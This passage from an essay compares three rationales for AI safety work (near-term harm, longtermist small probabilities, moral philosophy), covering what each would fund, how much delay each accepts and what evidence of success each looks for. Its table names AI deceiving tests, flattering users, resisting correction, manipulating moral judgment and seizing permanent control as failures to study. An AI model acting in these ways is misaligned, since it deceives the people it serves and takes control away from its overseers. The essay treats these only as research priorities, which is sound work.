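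The argument lowers the stakes by an amount nobody can estimate, but it is far too weak to overturn the small-probability rationale. If there would otherwise be 10¹⁶ future lives, a replacement future that was 99 percent as good would still lose the equivalent of 10¹⁴. The argument does change which failures a longtermist should fear most. An AI that kills people and then does nothing of value, or fills the galaxy with suffering, would be worse than one that had absorbed enough of our values to live well without us. That makes research on what AI systems want, and on whether they feel anything, more important than a simple count of human lives suggests.

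### What each rationale would fund

The moral-philosophy rationale also weakens if future people don't count, though less than one might expect. If people now living could reach the age of 1,400, they would have to live for centuries under whatever values AI had made permanent. But the rationale can no longer appeal to the interests of anyone born later or, on many versions of the person-affecting view, to much of the concern about which digital minds to create.

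The table sets out what each rationale favours. An asterisk marks work that all three support.

| | Near-term harm | Small probabilities | Moral philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to study | Cheating and flattery in today's products; loss of control within decades; deception that tests miss\*; resistance to correction\* | Permanent takeover, above all by AI with cruel or empty goals; deception that tests miss\*; resistance to correction\* | Obedience to mistaken values; manipulation of people's moral judgment; deception that tests miss\*; resistance to correction\* |
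| Delay to accept | From none to about ten years in most cases, if success would greatly lengthen lives; longer if it wouldn't | Decades or more, as long as research keeps lowering the risk and other dangers stay small | Until people can safely revise an AI's values; Dai thinks humanity may need a century or more |
| Evidence of success | Fewer deaths and break-ins; lower failure rates in ordinary use | Correct predictions of how each new and more capable model will fail | People can tell good moral arguments from persuasive bad ones, and can change a released system's values |

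People can want the two marked kinds of work for different reasons. Someone hoping for a longer life needs tests that catch deception so that a safe system isn't held back for years. A longtermist needs them because there may be no second attempt, and Dai would want them to show whether an AI adviser is misleading its user. All three also want to be able to correct a system that has gone wrong, though someone worried about next year's chatbots may be satisfied if the company can withdraw a bad update.

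They could work together for years and still disagree once the system was ready. If they estimated the remaining risk from tests at 5 percent, the first might want to launch immediately, the second to wait another twenty years, and the third to ask who had decided what the system should value.
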